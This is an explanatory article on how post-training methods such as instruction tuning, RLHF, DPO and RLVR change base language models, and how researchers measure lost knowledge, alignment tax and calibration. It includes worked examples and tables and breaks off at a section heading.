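# When post-training damages reasoning, and how the damage is measured across model families

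## How post-training changes a base model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it uses far less data. It turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its final answer.

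Post-training usually raises scores on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following, but researchers have also reported damage. Some found that a model's confidence no longer matched how often it was right, or that its answers had become more alike. Others found problems that the base model could solve and the post-trained model could not. Judging these reports requires knowing how post-training changes a model's probabilities and how the researchers tested the two models, because they rarely test both in the same way.

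### The training stages

A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question, so it "does not answer you" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the base version of Ministral 3, with three billion parameters, continues an instruction as if it were the opening of a document, while an instruction-tuned model carries it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributes this behavior to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

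The phases have become less distinct since then. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes deliberately including instruction data and reasoning traces in the later stages of base-model training. A recent base model may therefore have trained on many questions with answers attached.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a base model to answer prompts by using examples of good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes three differences from pretraining. Each training example pairs an instruction with a response. A chat template of special tokens and role labels marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Only the response tokens count towards the training loss, so the model learns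 to produce responses rather than predict instructions. SFT datasets vary widely in size. InstructGPT's had about 13,000 prompts, while the dataset for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, had about 2.27 million examples, with reasoning traces that came largely from other companies' models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) spells out the usual assumption about the rankings, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability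 that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, a person has a 73% chance of preferring it. The reward therefore measures what people like, and a correct answer scores higher only to the extent that the people ranking it recognise correctness and favour it.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the same kind of pairs but drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

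$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, each measured from where it started. DPO is also cheap. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 models, timed PPO at roughly 28 hours on two machines and DPO at about 4 hours on one, for average scores that came out nearly equal. The word "human" in all this has become loose. For Olmo 3 Think the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, and that rule took the place of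 a human judge.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on prompts whose answers a program can check. Lambert and colleagues, who named the method, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used about 30,000 prompts, drawn from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems) and instructions with checkable constraints. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, so the reward does not depend on the reasoning that led there. Training makes the model more likely to end on an answer the checker accepts. Their eight-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K test questions and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. It fell from 68.7% to 68.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and from 56.1% to 55.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Some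 runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere.

### What the reward does to the probabilities

RLHF in its standard form, and RLVR as Lambert and colleagues ran it, share one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers to a prompt. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the new model's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's, averaged over the new model's own answers. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without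 a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The best solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over answers, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

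$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/$\beta$). DPO aims at the same solution by its different route. The formula is much older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

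Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The products sum to 4.71, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. This distribution is the optimum, with an objective of about 0.77. A policy that always gives A has an average reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the old model is 0.69, so its objective is 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.65, the same as the old model's.

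If A is the correct answer, accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 78%. Confidence, measured as the probability of the favoured answer, rises by the same amount whether or not A is correct, so a reward that favours a wrong answer makes the model more confident and less accurate. Sampled answers also become less varied, with the share other than A falling from half to about a fifth. The size of all three effects depends on $\beta$. A's probability is 99.6% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 53% when $\beta$ is 5.

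C keeps 4%, and for any finite reward and positive $\beta$ the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero. It also can't create an answer that the old model could never produce, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that where one might expect a probability of zero, a language model usually assigns an extremely small one. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, which *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states as a theorem. If A and B had both earned a reward of 1, their odds would still be five to three, and B's probability would have risen to 0.36. For RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward, the ideal solution would shift probability away from wrong answers and keep the correct ones in the same proportions.

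Real training does not reach that ideal. With a reward of 10 and the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Lambert and colleagues chose for their eight-billion-parameter model, reward/$\beta$ is 200, and the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. A model at that optimum would almost never miss a question that the starting model had an appreciable chance of getting right. The actual model scored 87.6% on GSM8K test questions. These were not the training prompts, but the gap is still enormous. PPO works from samples and takes small steps, and Lambert and colleagues kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

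*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ can destroy variety, even though the formula preserves it, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution under any setting of its parameters. That distribution is the old model with its wrong answers filtered out. The optimiser instead moves towards distributions that it can reach and that are almost always correct, which tend to repeat a few answers. The argument is qualitative and does not predict how quickly variety is lost.

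Experiments with the penalty have had mixed results. *Tülu 3* reports that lowering $\beta$ let the model drift further from its starting point, and that more drift typically went with a lower average score across the test suite. In the planning tasks of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), output diversity fell continuously without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of $\beta$ on a model with half a billion parameters. With the strongest penalty, the model kept most of its original variety on the PantryPlan task and found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On the MathIR task, the same setting hurt performance, and the model's success rate within eight attempts was only 20.7%, compared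 with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions from earlier in training.

Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of their reinforcement learning. They call this common practice and saw no instability from it. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes the target. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all probability on the highest-reward answer, or splits it in any proportion among answers that tie for the highest reward.

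### Why the two models get different prompts

A base model needs a pattern to continue. According to Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on post-training, the standard practice is to place three to eight or more worked examples before the real question, with five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. A post-trained model now normally gets the question alone, inside its chat template. Chan and colleagues note that in the instruction-tuning data, the text after the assistant marker is always a successful response. The marker therefore serves the same purpose for a post-trained model as worked examples do for a base model. Before post-training, the marker means very little. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model, simple plain-text prompts worked far better than the usual post-training templates, because the base model's data left out most special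 formatting.

Giving each model the prompt that suits it is reasonable, but it makes the scores harder to compare. The Olmo 3 base model with seven billion parameters scored 40.0% on MATH with four worked examples and up to 1,024 tokens of output. The Think model made from it scored 95.1% with no examples and up to 32,768 tokens. Elicitation (the prompt, format and sampling that a tester uses to draw out an ability) is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but these two scores can't isolate the effect of training because the prompt and output budget also changed.

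In an older comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the plain GPT-3 base model 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Part of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from prompting, though the comparison measured preferences rather than test scores.

Chan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a base model may give a wrong answer because it is predicting a text that contains one. Good textbooks print wrong answers to explain the mistake, and the researchers found such passages in an open pretraining corpus, including one that demonstrates a common error in supply-and-demand analysis. A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option, then explains why it is wrong, has predicted such a text quite well. Worked examples with correct answers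 in the prompt make this less likely but cannot rule it out. The objection matters for any claim of damage because a score that understates the base model's ability will hide a loss or turn it into an apparent gain.

### What a lower score can mean

An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by training a model to be helpful or safe. Early reports of an alignment tax relied on drops in benchmark scores. The cleanest evidence comes from testing a base model and a post-trained version of it on the same questions. Even then, a lower score after training has three possible explanations: the model may have lost the ability, it may still have the ability but the test fails to elicit it, or it may have done as well as before and the measurement may be wrong.

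Mismeasurement is the easiest of these to check, because the tester can reuse the model's outputs. The tester grades them again with a different answer reader (the program that finds the final answer in the output) or reads a sample by hand. If the score recovers, the training did not cause the fall. Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model. Lambert cites a case in which three bugs in a serving program called vLLM kept the success rate of the model Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. After the fixes it was 99.9%, with the same weights. Scores also vary by chance. Across repeated runs of 14 models, the Olmo 3 developers found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on MATH. A one-point fall on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse. Olmo 3 Think's fall from 94.4% to 92.4% on MATH between its SFT and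 DPO stages, each an average of three runs, is too large to be explained by chance.

A tester can detect failed elicitation by keeping the weights fixed and changing the prompt, the template, the output limit or the number of attempts. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT. A tester who tried only one plain prompt would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do these tasks.

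Repeated sampling is especially informative after reinforcement learning. In the three-answer example, suppose that C was the correct answer and the reward was mistaken. The new model finds C in 4% of single attempts, down from 20% for the old model. In ten attempts, the new model has a 35% chance of finding C at least once, compared with 89% for the old one. In a hundred attempts, the new model's chance rises to 99%, so C has become rare but has not disappeared. Repeated sampling is only a useful test on open-ended questions, because a hundred blind guesses will pass almost any multiple-choice item.

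Researchers can infer that a model has lost an ability when neither regrading its answers nor better elicitation restores its score, but the inference is only as strong as their search for such a fix. It also helps to measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which requires no sampling or answer parser. This check can mislead on hard problems, because a reasoning model may need its chain of thought before the correct answer becomes likely.

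In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of their Think model that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on responses from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. All ten scores fell, by between 2.5 and 11.9 points. Chance does not explain so consistent a drop, and a single faulty answer reader is unlikely to, since the benchmarks include mathematics, multiple choice and code that the graders run. The averages don't show whether the model lost an ability or the ability became harder to elicit. Distinguishing the two would require many samples per question from both versions. When the same responses were instead used as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9.

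## Which questions are lost and which are gained

### Early reports of an alignment tax

The InstructGPT paper gave an early and influential account of the alignment tax. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene) and translation from French to English. Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which adds a third term to the objective:

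$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The extra term reduced the regressions on all of these benchmarks. The model even overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation, and labelers liked its answers about as much as before. Raising the KL penalty instead cut the reward sharply and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. A likely reason is that the penalty only covers answers to the reinforcement learning prompts, whereas pretraining text covers most of what the base model learned.

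Later that year Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that RLHF's effect on benchmark accuracy depended on model size. They tested Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' accuracy on a range of language benchmarks. It raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and left them about the same when it did. Since the gain disappeared when examples were provided, RLHF seems to have made the larger models' existing abilities easier to elicit rather than given them new ones.

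OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that RLHF did not improve exam performance, and lowered it unless the developers actively worked to prevent this. The averages are therefore probably close because the developers had already countered a loss.

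Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a range of remedies, mainly on a model with three billion parameters. For a given level of reward, simply averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF preserved more of its old benchmark performance than the alternatives did. They then improved on this by averaging the weights in different proportions for different layers.

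All of these studies measured the tax as a difference between average scores. Averages can hide changes on individual questions, since a model that gets 100 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 100 right that it used to get wrong, has the same average as before.

### Counting the changes question by question

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared almost 30 models, question by question, with the checkpoints they came from. They used 12 benchmarks that divide into nearly 100 subtests, and their appendix adds six open-ended mathematics tests. A question that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards counts as forgetting, or "lost", and one that went from wrong to right counts as backward transfer, or "gained".

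Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so some of these changes are just luck. A model may guess correctly before training and guess wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly among its $k$ options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. A guess succeeds with probability $1/k$ and fails with probability $(k-1)/k$, so there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ failed ones. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right by luck is

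$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

If a model scores 80% on four-option questions, its 20% error rate implies that 6.7% of its answers were lucky guesses, so it answered 73.3% correctly without guessing.

A loss by pure chance requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. If these are independent, the expected share of such losses is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

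The expected share of chance gains is $(1-a_{\text{pre}})$ times $(1-a_{\text{post}})/(k-1)$, which is the same number. The method subtracts it from both counts and sets any negative result to zero.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and training lowers its accuracy from 80% to 78%, with 90 questions lost and 70 gained. In total, 160 answers switched between right and wrong, and a paired significance test would use only those. Before training, about 67 of the model's correct answers were lucky guesses, and afterwards 22% of its answers are wrong, so chance accounts for about 67 × 0.22, or 15, questions in each direction. Subtracting 15 from both counts leaves about 75 lost and 55 gained, so the net loss is still 20.

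The paper's example contains an arithmetic error. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, raw forgetting is 10%, and the paper gives a corrected figure of about 6%. The formula's chance term is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, so the corrected figure should be 8%.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem. If a model had to guess the answer to a question before training, it probably still has to guess afterwards. In that case, a lucky guess turns into a wrong answer 75 times in 100, not 22. In the example above, the 67 lucky guesses would then produce 50 chance losses, along with 50 chance gains, and the corrected counts would be 40 lost and 20 gained. The published correction is therefore too small whenever the two models are unsure about the same questions, which must be common when one is made from the other.

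### Would the same model flip on a second run?

Sampling, like guessing, can cause spurious changes. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model could answer the same question differently between runs. Some answers would therefore change from right to wrong even without post-training.

Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time, for an accuracy of 80%. If a tester runs it twice, about 50 questions will go from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right. The guessing correction removes 13 of each, leaving 3.7% apparent forgetting even though the model has not changed. On the open-ended tests, the correction removes nothing because there are no options to guess from.

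The study partly controls for this. Each test has at least three runs with different random seeds, and the tables give a mean and a standard deviation. More runs make the count of lost questions more precise, but they don't remove the losses that sampling alone would cause. To reduce these chance losses, the study also compares pairs of runs and counts a question as lost only if the old model was right in both runs and the new model was wrong in both. In the example, a question that the model gets right half the time would be counted as lost once in sixteen times, and the apparent forgetting would fall to about 1.5% of the questions on which the runs agree. This stricter measure correlated strongly with the original one across subtests and left the overall trends the same, so the comparisons between models and subjects look sound, though the exact percentages are less certain.

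The paper does not report a baseline comparison of the starting model with itself, but its comparison of QwQ-32B with INTELLECT-2 is close to one. INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect made by further reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. It lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training left the model largely unchanged. If so, sampling noise in a strong model of this size is about 1% after the correction. On the open-ended mathematics tests, INTELLECT-2 lost 4.0% and gained 6.1%. A weaker model answers more questions inconsistently, so its noise is probably larger.

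### Results by stage and subject

The table gives the share of questions lost and gained for seven of the models, after the correction for guessing. The totals leave out the open-ended mathematics tests.

| Model | Training | Total: lost / gained | Open-ended mathematics: lost / gained | "Culture": lost / gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (32B) | Instruction tuning | 6.7 / 8.2 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
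| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Instruction tuning | 10.8 / 11.4 | 1.6 / 11.8 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| QwQ (32B) | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 / 10.3 | 1.1 / 54.8 | 15.7 / 2.9 |
| R1 Distill Llama (8B) | Reasoning, from a base model | 9.3 / 15.4 | 0.6 / 49.2 | 29.0 / 2.8 |
| s1.1 (32B) | A little reasoning data, from an instruct model | 3.9 / 6.2 | 1.4 / 32.2 | 7.5 / 4.6 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics only | 28.8 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 14.6 | 49.9 / 0.5 |
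| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct (7B) | Mathematics, with reinforcement learning | 21.4 / 6.7 | 2.1 / 23.6 | 27.0 / 3.4 |

On balance, post-training has greatly raised reasoning performance. Harmon and colleagues found that QwQ-32B solved 72.3% of the open-ended mathematics problems, while its base model solved 18.7%. Only 1.1% of the problems went from right to wrong. Gains in multiple-choice mathematics and logic were smaller but still well above the losses. For R1 Distill Llama, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama base model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, 35.0% of the mathematics questions went from wrong to right and 3.3% went from right to wrong. In logic, the figures were 28.9% and 4.8%.

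Part of this gain comes from the prompts. The post-trained models received instructions to reason step by step, while the base models received worked examples to show them the format. On MMLU, which supplies many of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, the base models' examples contained no reasoning. An MMLU gain therefore combines the effects of training and of writing out the steps.

The s1.1 result doesn't have this problem, because s1.1 and the Qwen instruct model it came from got the same kind of prompt. Training on about a thousand worked solutions raised the model's score on open-ended mathematics from 33.4% to 64.3%. The training probably taught it to write the long chains of thought that let it use mathematics it already knew, since so few examples are hardly enough to teach much new mathematics.

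The losses concentrate in two categories, culture and knowledge, but the names are misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the other asks for a film similar to those on a list. "Knowledge" combines two MMLU subjects with a task on counting objects and a set of reading-comprehension questions about children's stories. A model that gets worse at counting can therefore score lower on "knowledge" without having forgotten any facts.

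Results are much better for the larger blocks of factual questions, which are filed under liberal arts and under science and technology. Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 7.6% and gained 9.8% in liberal arts, and lost 5.9% and gained 15.1% in science and technology. QwQ-32B lost 3.1% and gained 6.3% in liberal arts. The researchers grouped subtests partly by whether they showed similar trends in forgetting, which makes the differences between categories look sharper than a grouping fixed in advance would.

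Larger models lost less overall. Across the Qwen2.5 instruct models, the total loss fell from 8.5% at three billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, even though the larger model had more knowledge to lose. By the study's estimate of each base model's true knowledge, the small model lost about 17% of it and the large one about 9%. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022. In the "knowledge" category, however, losses rose from 6.8% for the smallest Qwen2.5 instruct model to 15.3% for the largest, with a peak of 23.4% at 14 billion parameters. Part of the overall improvement may be a fall in noise, since a model that is more confident in its answers changes fewer of them between runs.

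The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. Models trained only on mathematics or code usually lost more than models trained on a broader mix, and Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These comparisons were not controlled, because the finished models came from different developers and also differed in starting point and amount of data.

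Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct is the exception among the reasoning models that started from a base model, with large losses in nearly every category. It lost 26.0% of the commonsense questions and 23.7% of the liberal arts questions. The researchers read its answers and found that the main cause was weak adherence to the prompt. It also sometimes produced random text in several languages. When they used a language model instead of pattern matching to find the final answers, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's losses shrank, but it remained an outlier. The 21.4% in the table probably comes from pattern matching, because Harmon and colleagues reported the same figure in the 2025 version of the paper, which did not include this check. The loss therefore reflects both measurement error and a real failure to follow instructions, and the study cannot show how much of the underlying knowledge survived.

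The code-trained models had a similar problem. When the answer options were numbers, some models gave the number instead of the letter the prompt required, and others put the answer inside a Python program.

Harmon and colleagues also tried merging the weights from before and after training, the remedy that had worked for Lin and colleagues, but it mostly failed. The likely reason is that averaging two sets of weights works when they are close together, and heavy reasoning or code training can push them too far apart. Merging brought a small improvement on OpenThinker, a reasoning model for which the change in the weights was only 1.8% as large as the original weights. For its successor, OpenThinker3, the change was about 20%, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without ever reaching an answer. For Qwen2.5 Coder, the change was 87%.

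### Reasoning models and the recall of facts

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruct and reasoning versions of eight released models and found that the reasoning versions did better on tests of pure recall. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning training erased facts. One benchmark, PopQA, asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and another, MedConceptsQA, asks what medical codes mean. When the prompt simply asked for the answer, the reasoning model did better on the medical codes in all eight pairs, by 6 to 27 points. On PopQA its lead reached 13 points, though in one pair there was almost none.

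The reasoning models appear to do better because they search. When asked what procedure code 57.95 means, the instruct model tried to recall the answer directly and failed. The reasoning model worked down from the chapter to the range of codes and then to the specific procedure, the replacement of a urinary catheter.

Zhang and colleagues then told the instruct models to search in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 54.1% to 71.7% on the medical codes, and its deficit against DeepSeek-R1 shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. In three of the other pairs, the instruct model moved slightly ahead of its counterpart. The share of questions that the instruct version of Kimi-K2.5 missed in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%. Its weights had not changed, so the model already had the facts for most of these questions, but a plain prompt had failed to elicit them.

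These comparisons do not isolate reinforcement learning, because the released versions may differ in several stages of training. A smaller experiment addresses this by training Qwen3-8B-Instruct on PopQA questions about obscure facts. The model could not answer these questions, and the facts never appeared together with their answers in the text corpora the researchers searched. The test questions covered common facts that the model had also failed to produce in three attempts, and they involved different kinds of relation from the training questions. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts. Training on newly sampled answers was important to this gain. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers and sampled new ones for each batch, recall reached 9.6%.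 When they sampled the answers only once, before training, it reached 2.4%.

That test can only detect gains, however, because it contains only questions the model had failed. A full account would also count the facts the model knew before training and missed afterward. About 90% of the test questions also remained unanswered, so reinforcement learning made accessible only a small part of what the model had presumably seen. Not every reasoning model benefited. Distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning, often did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than base and instruct models. They copied the phrases of self-correction without giving up their wrong answers.

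### Forgetting as a change in behaviour

Training can also change a model in ways that hardly affect its accuracy. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, default behaviour or reliability in following instructions. Its evaluation suite, also called CapTrack, draws on 28 existing benchmarks to test what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default (such as how long its answers are and when it refuses), and how well it keeps to formats, uses tools and stays consistent over several turns.

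The study took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained them further on legal or medical data. It therefore describes what happens when a company adapts someone else's finished model, and does not measure the damage from turning a base model into an assistant. All results are percentage changes from the starting model's score, so a 10% fall from a score of 50 is a fall of five points.

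Under matched training conditions, further instruction tuning did much more damage than DPO, with average changes of −12.66% and −2.71% respectively. On the reasoning benchmarks, instruction tuning on legal data lowered the Llama models' scores by 8.2%, while DPO lowered them by 1.2%. The Qwen models' scores barely changed. Scores for knowledge and skills, which include mathematics and code, fell by 11.3% in the Gemma models and 4.3% in the Llama models.

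Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from model size, whereas Harmon and colleagues did. But the two studies measure different things, and an average score that falls because a model has become terse or refuses more often may not follow the same trend as a count of lost answers.

The largest changes were in default behaviour. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Gemma models' answers became 39.3% less verbose and the Llama models' 35.8%. When a task left out necessary information, the Gemma models' compliance rate fell by 54.9% because they refused more often. Other losses were easy to miss on standard tests. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge benchmark and 0.7% on instruction following, but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages.

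Whether all of these changes count as damage is partly a matter of taste. A lawyer may prefer short answers, and refusing a task that lacks necessary information can be the right response. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drift is a trade-off that depends on the application. A fall in verbosity does not directly measure reasoning. The 16.4% loss in other languages is more clearly damage, because it is a loss of correct answers.

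Further training with DPO reversed some of the Llama models' losses. Their instruction following was down 13.5% after instruction tuning, but only 1.7% after DPO. Coverage, meaning how much of the relevant information their answers included, went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. This suggests that instruction tuning had changed the models' tendencies more than their abilities, although DPO used 126,000 preference pairs and may have retaught some of the behaviour.

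Changing the data did not prevent the drift. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, some capabilities held up better and others worse. Merging the trained model with the original reduced forgetting, as did low-rank adaptation, which restricts training to a small set of added weights. However, the more of the old behaviour these methods kept, the more of the improvement on legal tasks they lost.

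## Whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy

Counts of lost and gained answers don't show whether the model was nearly certain of a wrong answer or barely preferred it, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to check. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Most comparisons with a true base model find that post-training makes models overconfident even as it raises their accuracy. The size of the damage depends heavily on how the tester measures confidence, and some studies that report it start from a model that is called "base" but isn't one.

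### Measuring calibration

A tester needs two things for each answer: a confidence between 0 and 1, and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

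where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

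$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows all three measures for the same 100 answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
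| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| Rescaled to 75% and 50% | 0 | 0.213 | 0.63 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

ECE is zero in the last two rows, although a model that gives 65% every time doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about this weakness and add that ECE also changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score penalises both inflated confidence and confidence that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling completely repairs the first fault, which affects the model in the top row, but cannot repair the second, which affects the model in the bottom row.

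A tester can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, by asking it to state a percentage, or by asking it whether an answer is true and reading the probability it assigns to "true". The tester can also sample many answers and count how many agree.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

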